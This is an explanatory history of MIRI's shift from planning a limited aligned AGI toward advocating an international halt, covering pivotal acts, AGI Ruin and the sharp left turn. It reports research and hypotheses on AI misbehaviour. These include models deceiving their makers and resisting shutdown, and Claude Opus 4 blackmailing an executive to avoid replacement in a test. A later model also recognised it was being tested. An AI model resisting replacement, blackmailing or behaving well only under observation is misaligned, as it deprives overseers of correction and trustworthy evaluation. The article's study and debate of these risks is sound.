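# MIRI's turn from building aligned AGI to advocating an international halt, 2022–2025

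## The plan before 2022: a limited aligned AGI to end the period of danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. For about two decades it worked mainly on the technical question of how to build a safe smarter-than-human AI. In 2023 it began to call for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In arguing for a halt, MIRI kept the vocabulary of its older plan and much of the reasoning.

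Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006, its stated purpose on tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders wanted to build this AI as fast as possible. MIRI later recounted that they had assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the one around the web forum LessWrong. According to MIRI's own chronology, it took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on the mathematics of the safety problem.

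Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all kinds of thinking. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. The problem arises because developers do not write a modern AI's goals into its code. They use a method called gradient descent, which automatically adjusts the system in many small steps until its outputs score well, but a good score does not determine what goals the finished system pursues. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, compared this with evolution, which shaped human brains for passing on genes but produced humans who invented birth control.

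MIRI's early ambition was an AGI that would steer the long-term future by itself, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "Sovereign". A task-directed AGI is a more modest goal. People give it limited, specified jobs, and it stops when each one is done. The reference article *Task AGI* gives several reasons why this might be easier to make safe. The system can check with its operators before and during a job, and its makers can limit its power to what the job needs. Explaining to a machine how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects may also be simpler than explaining everything that humans value. The article describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that the people giving the orders would face a standing temptation to misuse the system.

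MIRI's interest shifted toward limited AGI around 2016. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, described the shift as recent and gave the example of an AGI that could paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink-painted cars.

### Eight steps, worked out backward

By December 2017, the limited AGI was a specific step in a larger plan. In its yearly fundraiser post, MIRI (2017) started with the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely bring that about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do immediately.

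1. **A good long-run future.** Humanity works out what the best future would be and brings it about. Nobody can yet say much with confidence about what that is, so anyone who rushed to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. **A stable period.** People need time to improve their judgement and, among other things, to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** This is MIRI's name for the time during which someone could build an AGI that destroys humanity. While it lasts, people have to make irreversible decisions in a hurry.
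4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** Someone has to hold a technology powerful enough to close that period.
5. **Task-directed AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. It therefore thought the likeliest route was an AGI that automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. **A minimal aligned AGI.** The developers build a system with only the capabilities those tasks require, since each further capability makes alignment harder.
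7. **A suitable project that understands its system.** MIRI split this into a technological lead for an "operationally adequate" project (7a) and a thorough grasp, by its developers, of how the system breaks problems down and what each part of it is working on (7b).
8. **Steering toward designs that are easy to align.** Leading researchers have to choose their approach early with this in mind. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

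MIRI placed its own work at step 8. Its researchers looked for gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making, hoping developers could one day choose a design and fully explain why it was safe. MIRI intended to share what it learned with the leading developers, with whom it was generally on good terms. Anyone from a small startup to a multinational collaboration might build the AGI.

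Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the scheme in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, but some readers had taken it for MIRI's organisational plan. Bensinger also explained that developers should over-engineer a "minimal aligned AGI" for safety and give it as few capabilities as would suffice. Some had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was advising developers to do a little alignment work and then deploy. He added that a good plan should still fail safely if the system turned out much smarter than its makers intended.

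Every step in this plan had to succeed, and MIRI openly said that it did not believe any existing project met the conditions in 7a, the weakest step. Yudkowsky had spelled out those conditions a month earlier for an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, the resulting document, which MIRI published in 2022, lists leadership that fully understands the danger, the ability to keep ideas secret, security good enough to stop major governments from quietly stealing the code, a real commitment to the common good, a technical lead able to devise new and deep safety measures, and enough resources for a lead of one to two years over everyone else.

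The lead mattered because Yudkowsky expected at least a year in which the project's AGI would not yet be safe to use for even the smallest sufficient task. During that time, anyone with a copy of the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Even if the project succeeded, the first task-directed AGI could not defend anyone against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch all other AGI work closely and would hold a veto over every later use of the technology.

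That is a great deal of power in few hands, and Yudkowsky did not trust governments with it, though six years later he was asking them to enforce a worldwide stop. He listed a single global project, with some way to keep rivals from arising, as "Unrealistic". He advised against even trying to create one because he thought the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor.

### What counts as a pivotal act

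MIRI uses the term "pivotal act" for what the limited AGI would do to end the acute risk period. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Such an action secures a win for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one. The word "pivotal" at first also covered disasters of the same size. By late 2021 researchers used it only for the good events and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones.

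Arbital marks the term as "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it, because a looser definition could let money meant for preventing catastrophe go to ordinary academic work. Suppose a donor offers grants for AI safety. A paper on robotic trucks and unemployment is much easier to finish than work on controlling something smarter than its makers. The applicant can always argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but the paper would still be only one small influence among many.

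By contrast, an act can qualify even if it doesn't ensure that alignment is solved. If a limited AGI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, they would have about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passed outside. They might still fail, but nobody else would have anything comparable, and everyone's best strategy would be very different afterward.

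The same article compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which represent superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops it, so drawing many harmless cards first is not reassuring. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1 percent is not pivotal either. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing is hugely significant, though Arbital adds that it is not necessarily good.

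Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count as pivotal acts. Candidates that do count include a task-directed AGI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage, and human intelligence enhancement strong enough to produce people well beyond the smartest alive today. Because the second needs no AGI, the definition does not require AGI, although MIRI's plan did. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is relevant to whether a treaty could count as a pivotal act.

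Designers of limited AI who use the concept of a pivotal act have to work out which act would be enough and would also let them build a much safer machine than one that can do anything. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe, but nobody can save the world with it. Much of this reasoning got lost as the phrase "pivotal act" spread. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates its wider use to 2020 and after, among people who had mostly picked it up from context and never read the definition.

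### The research of 2017 to 2020, and why MIRI kept it private

Technical progress on alignment had been MIRI's main goal since 2013. In the summer of 2016, MIRI planned to give about half its research effort to systems resembling present-day machine learning, under Jessica Taylor (MIRI 2016). The other half would stay on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should handle problems such as uncertainty about logic or being part of the world it reasons about.

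Within a year the plan had changed again. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner. They pointed to growing investment and to AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. The shift was moderate, and staff still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. In the same update, Soares scored past progress in five areas from 1 to 5. He gave work on logical uncertainty a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. He gave nothing above a 2 to "error tolerance" and "value specification", the areas closest to getting a real system to do what its makers want. This limited progress may explain why MIRI looked for a new approach.

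In 2017 MIRI raised enough money to expand. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the largest donation MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records a $3.75 million grant that October. The December fundraiser brought in another $2.5 million from 358 donors. MIRI, which was spending about $1.9 million a year, planned to hire around ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. Hiring was slower than planned. A year later, MIRI reported in *2018 in review* (2019) that it had added three and would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019.

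The new staff's work is known only in outline. Soares named three themes. The first was a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would be transparent and alignable from the start. The second was to find parts of thinking that could be made legible as thinking. The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect the results to be usable any time soon for tasks such as classifying pictures of cats.

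The aim was what MIRI calls "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old gets confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, and so did the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians developed better concepts, which ordinary students could then learn. Soares thought people were still confused about "optimisation" and "aiming" in AI, and that engineers could stumble into AGI without resolving that confusion, much as evolution produced human minds without any understanding.

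In 2018 MIRI made this research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would release results only by explicit decision, usually for a particular safety benefit. Soares mainly worried that a better theory of alignable AI might also help people build dangerous AI, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. He thought MIRI should spread alignment insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers and so makes results more trustworthy but no faster. But the insights might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. In that case, publishing them could shorten the time left before someone built dangerous AI.

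He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out.

Soares expected secrecy to cause substantial problems. It would make recruitment and fundraising harder, reduce outside feedback, limit MIRI's help to other researchers, and be a nuisance to maintain. It also made the programme harder for outsiders to judge. By his own account, the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Outsiders had to rely on MIRI's word when it described the work as promising in 2018 and when it said in 2020 that the work had largely failed.

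He was just as firm that MIRI was not trying to change the field's attitudes or persuade anybody. He argued that most people worried about AGI were already doing outreach, and that MIRI's advantage lay in "a straight shot at the core research problems". Five years later, MIRI ranked communication and policy above research.

### Did MIRI mean to build the system itself?

The secrecy has contributed to a continuing argument. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) attacked what he described as MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering AI of its own. Dai, who had argued against Yudkowsky's strategy since 2004, thought the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He argued that a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden safety problem. A careful team would therefore never switch the system on, which made the plan pointless, and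 switching it on anyway would be reckless. He added that most of the world would not have agreed to let such a group try, and that the example encouraged others to join the race. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied, partly as devil's advocate, that the case for the plan had always been that although it was very bad, every alternative looked worse.

Evidence from the earlier years supports Dai. A commenter in the same thread quotes a talk, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky says of building a friendly AI: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In October 2013 he met several outsiders to discuss strategy. MIRI (2014) lists among them Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it", according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's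 *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director before Soares, was less sure. He explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on the wording of the bylaws, which said MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, only "as necessary, implement" a smarter-than-human intelligence itself.

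MIRI's plan in the later years is less clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments on Dai's post. He said that, from a decade of regular contact with MIRI researchers, he understood the plan was to make technical progress, build up a research field, and improve the thinking of whoever would make the big decisions. Taylor replied that she remembered staff discussing possible pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, colleagues told her it had to be something much bigger. She took this to mean that MIRI was at least urging others to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI, though its confidentiality left its own intended role unclear. Habryka saw a big difference between seizing power and advising people who are going to build such a system anyway. After talking to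 both, Dai removed the phrase "take over the world" from his post.

The record fits a change of plan better than it fits either side's simplest version. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected MIRI, or something much like it, to build the AI. By the end of 2017 MIRI was publicly leaving that job to others, and a year later Soares wrote of carrying its understanding to "those who will need it" before AGI arrived. The private research could have been meant for building AGI or for advising those who did, since new foundations for optimisation are useful for both, and nothing public rules out that some staff still hoped to build. Even with MIRI as an adviser, though, Yudkowsky pictured it closely involved. In his 2017 account of an adequate project, the technical lead needed nearly unlimited authority over safety. Yudkowsky thought that in practice this meant trusting himself or Soares, and the only outsider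 he would consider was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI.

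## 2020 to 2022: why MIRI judged its technical research unlikely to succeed in time

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research MIRI had begun three years earlier had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

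Soares had cared most about the search for an alternative to gradient descent, and he was unsure whether it failed because the team carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He was more certain that alignment researchers, who work to a deadline, do better to drop a project that moves too slowly and look for one that could still affect the first AGI systems.

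MIRI's claim that its technical research was unlikely to succeed in time was weaker than the claim that nobody can align an AGI. It depended on how fast the research went and how soon someone would build AGI. Until 2023 MIRI worked almost entirely on this research.

Lack of money does not explain the failure. In 2020, MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, nearly four times what it spent in 2017, and donors gave it about $6.4 million. It held no formal winter fundraiser because it wanted to settle on a plan before asking people to fund it.

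Soares described MIRI as "regrouping". Some of the staff on the 2017 projects left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. The leadership considered housing several unrelated approaches, committing to a new one, or carrying some of the old theory into a later plan. It did not consider joining the rest of the field, because it was as pessimistic about most other alignment proposals as about its own. Some public theoretical work continued. Scott Garrabrant developed "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent without first fixing the boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy worked on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

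The search did not lead to a new programme that MIRI was ready to present. One employee, commenting under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), wrote that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, in which he called the situation "incredibly grim" and had no promising idea for research that would change it. He thought success now required a "positive model violation", meaning a surprise that showed his picture of the problem was wrong in a helpful way. He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, but they needed a large, closed project staffed by people he could trust, and he did not know how to create one.

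### One try, with no correction

Yudkowsky set out his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points that he admitted was poorly organised. He set a low standard for success: an AGI that carried out one sufficiently large task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. People with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, he thought, but without it they would have to get it right the first time.

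The argument begins with the premise that an unaligned AI above some level of ability will kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's usual illustration, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which gives it microscopic machines that can copy themselves. If the premise is true, a failure above that level would leave nobody alive to learn from it and try again.

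Engineers could still learn from weaker systems, so the argument also depends on a second premise, that weaker systems will not show all the faults of stronger ones. Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that behaves well to fool its makers, a problem he expected to appear only at high levels of ability. If the timing of this problem is typical, he reasoned, about half of all the problems with superintelligence will first appear after this one does. Researchers can try to provoke such faults early in a laboratory, but they have to guess which faults will arise and find remedies that still work in a much more capable system.

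Most of the disagreement is about this second premise. Few people doubt that a fatal mistake allows no second attempt, but how much researchers can learn from non-fatal mistakes is an empirical question, and in 2022 there was little evidence on it.

### Why ability might outrun aims

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) gave a reason to expect that the lessons would not carry over. He predicted that at some point an AI would begin to work well in areas far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour would not extend to those areas. He called this the "sharp left turn".

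He imagined a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more generally capable. It still predicts and plans well, but it now resists shutdown and deceives people when that is useful.

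Soares's proposed explanation was that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which training penalises whatever the task. Accurate beliefs and sound planning help with almost any goal, so many kinds of training push systems toward the same general skills. But two systems can behave identically throughout training while pursuing different goals, and nothing in the training distinguishes them. Soares therefore described the goal as a "free parameter". He also argued that an AI can achieve almost any goal better if nobody turns it off, so a more capable planner has more reason to get around a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

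He again used human evolution as evidence. People can now work out what would maximise the number of their descendants, but they still don't choose their meals on that basis. Soares stressed that the turn does not require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

One historical case is weak evidence for a general law. Soares listed several objections he had heard, among them that natural selection is an unintelligent designer and that human power came mainly from culture, which AI developers already have. He said he was summarising his view, not arguing for it further. He also granted that engineers who foresee the difficulty can adjust their training, which evolution could not do. The mechanism shows how good behaviour in training could fail to carry over, but it does not establish that this failure is close to certain,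 which is roughly how confident Soares was.

### Too weak to be dangerous, too weak to help

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that building only weak AI to avoid these problems would not stop somebody else from destroying the world six months later. He expected that about two years after the leading developer could build a world-destroying AI, five others would be able to. He concluded that one of the first developers had to use its AI for a pivotal act that would stop the others.

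His stock example was an AI that burns all the GPUs in the world. He used it as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation, because he thought every real candidate was too far outside acceptable political discussion to name. He then argued that there is no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while still too limited to threaten anyone. If people already knew how to stop every rival developer, they could do it without waiting for AI. Otherwise, the AI has to find a plan that they could not have found, and they will be unable to check all the consequences before it acts.

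MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on a limited, task-directed AGI to end the acute risk period. Such a system needs to be "corrigible", meaning that it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that permits its own shutdown without trying to bring it about. Yudkowsky still considered a corrigible, limited AGI less hopeless than an AI that runs the future by itself, because he thought human values were far too complicated to teach correctly on a first attempt. But he now thought both would kill everyone. Soares still recommended that the first AGI pursue simple, limited goals that would end the period of danger, so the plan had not changed, but MIRI's leaders no longer believed that anyone could carry it out in time.

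Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, who argued with Yudkowsky in the late-2021 conversations, did not accept that a single decisive act was necessary. According to one forum commenter, both thought that AI improves gradually, no project gets far ahead, and misaligned systems cause smaller disasters before any of them can cause a total one. On this view, careful developers can stay ahead, catch failures early and spread good methods, so that many actions over several years achieve what the pivotal act was meant to achieve. Yudkowsky thought this inadequate because he expected faster progress and a harder alignment problem. His argument about weak AI is much more persuasive to someone who already shares those expectations.

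### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Since people find it difficult to keep working toward a goal they don't expect to reach, he proposed a new goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

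He defined "dignity" in terms of the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98, which adds just over one bit. Going from 50 to 51 percent adds only about 0.06 bits. Gaining a full bit from 50 percent would require raising the chance to about 67 percent.

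In ordinary probability, both one-point improvements save the same expected number of lives. The logarithm also never changes which of two actions is better when both start from the same known chance of survival, because the one that raises the probability more also raises the log-odds more. Its use is mainly psychological, in that someone who thinks the world's chances are tiny can see that one project does twice as much good as another, even if the chance of survival looks like zero with either one.

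Counting bits of log odds instead of maximising the probability of survival can change decisions for people who are unsure how bad things are. A given number of bits changes that probability most when it is near 50 percent. Someone who maximises the overall probability therefore has a reason to favour work that would pay off if Yudkowsky were too pessimistic. One reader pointed out that someone who counts bits doesn't have this reason.

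In much of the post, Yudkowsky warned against desperate schemes, in which a person reasons that everyone is dead unless some unlikely assumption holds, and then plans as if it does. People seldom stop at one such assumption, and someone who makes three independent ones, each 10 percent likely, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He also expected such plans to do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He told readers not to lie or break their ethical rules in the hope of saving the world, arguing that the schemes would fail anyway and that people who had been deceived would not cooperate if a real opportunity came.

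Because of the date and title, many readers were unsure how much of the post to believe. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, Rob Bensinger explained that only two parts were jokes: the title, since a high estimate of doom is not a strategy, and the answer to the final question, where Yudkowsky pretends to confirm that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The rest represented Yudkowsky's views, though he used "0%" loosely. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to adopt this outlook.

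In his comment, Bensinger also traced the pessimism back to 2014, when the *Financial Times* reported Soares's view that there was only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so again. Yudkowsky's estimate seems to have fallen further, since he recalled working hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to even. About a year before the post, Bensinger had surveyed MIRI's researchers, and the five who answered put the risk from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

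Many readers disliked the slogan more than the strategy. A reply from the same month, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), took its phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player plans around the few cards that could still win. It presented this as the same strategy under a less depressing name. Commenters worried more about how people might act on it. Nobody can list everything that might save the world the way a card player can count the winning cards, and a person who wrongly believes there is only one way out may do something reckless to reach it. One commenter gave buying more time as an example of a goal that could inspire such dangerous plans.

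### Why MIRI did not yet ask for a halt

MIRI's leaders had considered a halt to AI development but did not expect it to work. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If all the powerful developers held back, he argued, they would only delay the disaster until weaker ones could cause it. He allowed one exception, in which progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned this only to show how little voluntary restraint could achieve.

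In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), Bensinger reported that his colleague Soares thought the world should ideally take a break from work leading toward AGI until people understood alignment better. But Bensinger wrote, "That move isn't available to us." Soares instead wanted individual companies to pause, or at least to stop publishing their advances, because each could buy a little time even if the others carried on.

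By then other people were asking why nobody was trying harder to slow AI down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, contrasted two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world: building an equally powerful but safe machine first, or preventing anyone from building one. She thought the second deserved at least some consideration. Grace noticed that alignment researchers were enthusiastic about enormous efforts to overcome enormous technical difficulties, yet tended to treat political difficulties as a reason not to start. She did not think it obvious that slowing AI was much harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone else built an unsafe one.

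A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it made no sense for MIRI to have almost zero hope of survival without even calling for a moratorium. The reader cited the 77 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war and the strong taboos that had held back human genetic engineering. A MIRI staff member replied that delaying AGI for 50 years would be harder than solving alignment. He said no government had ever managed anything comparable, and nobody could say which algorithms or how much computing power a ban would have to cover. A ten-year delay might be easier than alignment, but it would solve nothing unless people used the time well. He added that a long delay would certainly be hard, while the difficulty of alignment was still uncertain. He said MIRI would still be happy to promote a realistic proposal if somebody wrote one.

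These are reasonable grounds to expect a campaign to fail, but weaker grounds not to try one. MIRI's leaders also expected technical research to fail, and by their own rule a small improvement in the odds was worth pursuing. As the reader pointed out, they could have publicly asked for a halt without taking many researchers off alignment. MIRI seems to have compared a campaign with alignment research by how likely each was to succeed completely, and still preferred alignment research.

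### Was the judgement premature?

Very few people had ever worked on the problem as MIRI understood it. The 2017 programme was one group's attempt, with fewer new researchers than planned and almost no outside criticism, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large field could do. Soares partly agreed. He called it "flatly false" that he thought alignment extraordinarily difficult as a technical matter. He saw it as a normal problem of mastering a new science, and was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard parts. In a follow-up post, he developed this complaint by going through other researchers' proposals to show how they avoided addressing the sharp left turn.

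Yudkowsky doubted that more researchers would help. He thought a billion dollars would mostly fund useless work, because the field rewarded projects that were sure to yield a publishable paper and could not recognise real progress. He also doubted that eminent scientists from other fields would do better, because they were used to quick feedback on whether an idea was right, and alignment offered none. He may be right, but outsiders can hardly test his view, since it relies on his own judgement of which work counts as progress.

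A single new idea can suddenly make a hard subject manageable. Such a breakthrough was possible in alignment, and Yudkowsky's advice was meant to leave people ready to use one, but nobody could predict when it would come. *AGI Ruin* gives an example from neural networks. For decades, most of them used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds. Researchers eventually found that a far simpler rule worked much better. It passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but Yudkowsky's point was that people took decades to find and adopt this one, even with unlimited attempts. The MIRI staff member who answered the forum reader had also learned from ten years in the field how little intellectual progress a decade can bring.

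Language models posed a more direct challenge. Some of MIRI's older arguments had stressed how hard it would be to explain human values to a machine, but by 2022 language models could answer moral questions about as well as other questions, and they were proving helpful and easy to direct. Soares answered that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, he wrote, but a chimpanzee that became much cleverer would be no more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of evolutionary fitness. He expected AI systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the "sharp left turn", giving people a false sense of safety.

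That answer makes the theory hard to refute. Soares acknowledged the problem and called it inconvenient. He said that a real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not specify the levels beforehand. A theory that predicts reassuring evidence until the disaster can still be correct, but such evidence cannot support it, so most of the confidence has to come from the analogy with evolution and the abstract argument about goals. Other researchers have argued instead that alignment generalises further than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

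### How later evidence bears on the judgement

MIRI's leaders were right to worry about time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the independent evaluator METR found that the best model of March 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. It estimated that this task length had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. AI that can do longer tasks can also do more alignment research, but this helps only where researchers can tell good results from bad ones, and Yudkowsky had said that the field could not.

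Researchers have made real but partial progress in reading the insides of AI systems. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had complained that nobody could look at a model's internal numbers and tell whether it was planning to kill people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced some of the steps by which one of the company's models reached its answers. It showed, for example, that when writing a rhyming poem, the model picked possible rhyme words before starting a line. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and finding a planned rhyme is much easier than ruling out a hidden plan to do harm.

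*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published by Anthropic, tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when given access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. Explicit instructions against blackmail made it less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rate does not show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Still, the models could discuss ethics fluently and showed the gap Soares had described between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. This was not a sharp left turn, because the models had not suddenly outgrown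 their training and people could study the failure afterwards.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, misbehaved much less often than its predecessors in Anthropic's own tests, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). If training caused the improvement, developers can correct at least some dangerous behaviour after seeing it in systems that are not yet lethal, and they can learn more from weaker systems than *AGI Ruin* allowed. But the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases. Good scores alone therefore cannot show how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

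## 2023: the TIME op-ed and its call for a worldwide moratorium

In November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained 100 million users within two months, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). GPT-4, a stronger language model, followed in March 2023. Some of MIRI's staff had not expected models this good and became more pessimistic, because it now seemed more plausible to them that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. But ChatGPT also got many people talking about AI for the first time, and they took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

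In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He was on sabbatical and burned out after twenty years of working on AI alignment. He told the hosts that ChatGPT was not smart enough to be dangerous, but that he expected a later system to kill everyone. The hosts dropped their plan to end the episode by discussing what AI might mean for cryptocurrency.

One host asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful with AI, since they had so far avoided destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said AI was much harder. He asked the hosts to imagine that people could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent, that a pile of it spat out gold, and that a big enough pile would set fire to the atmosphere, though nobody could calculate how big. Governments would have to control detergent everywhere, against the wishes of people who were getting rich from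 it. He could not see how the world would reach a ban. But when the hosts asked what he would do with godlike power in the 2020s, he said he would start by shutting down all the GPU clusters (large banks of AI chips).

Yudkowsky already thought a shutdown was the right use of unlimited power, and within weeks he was publicly asking for one. This took a small amount of hope, which he said came from friends telling him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

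### The six-month pause

In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures soon after the release, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 31,000.

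The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

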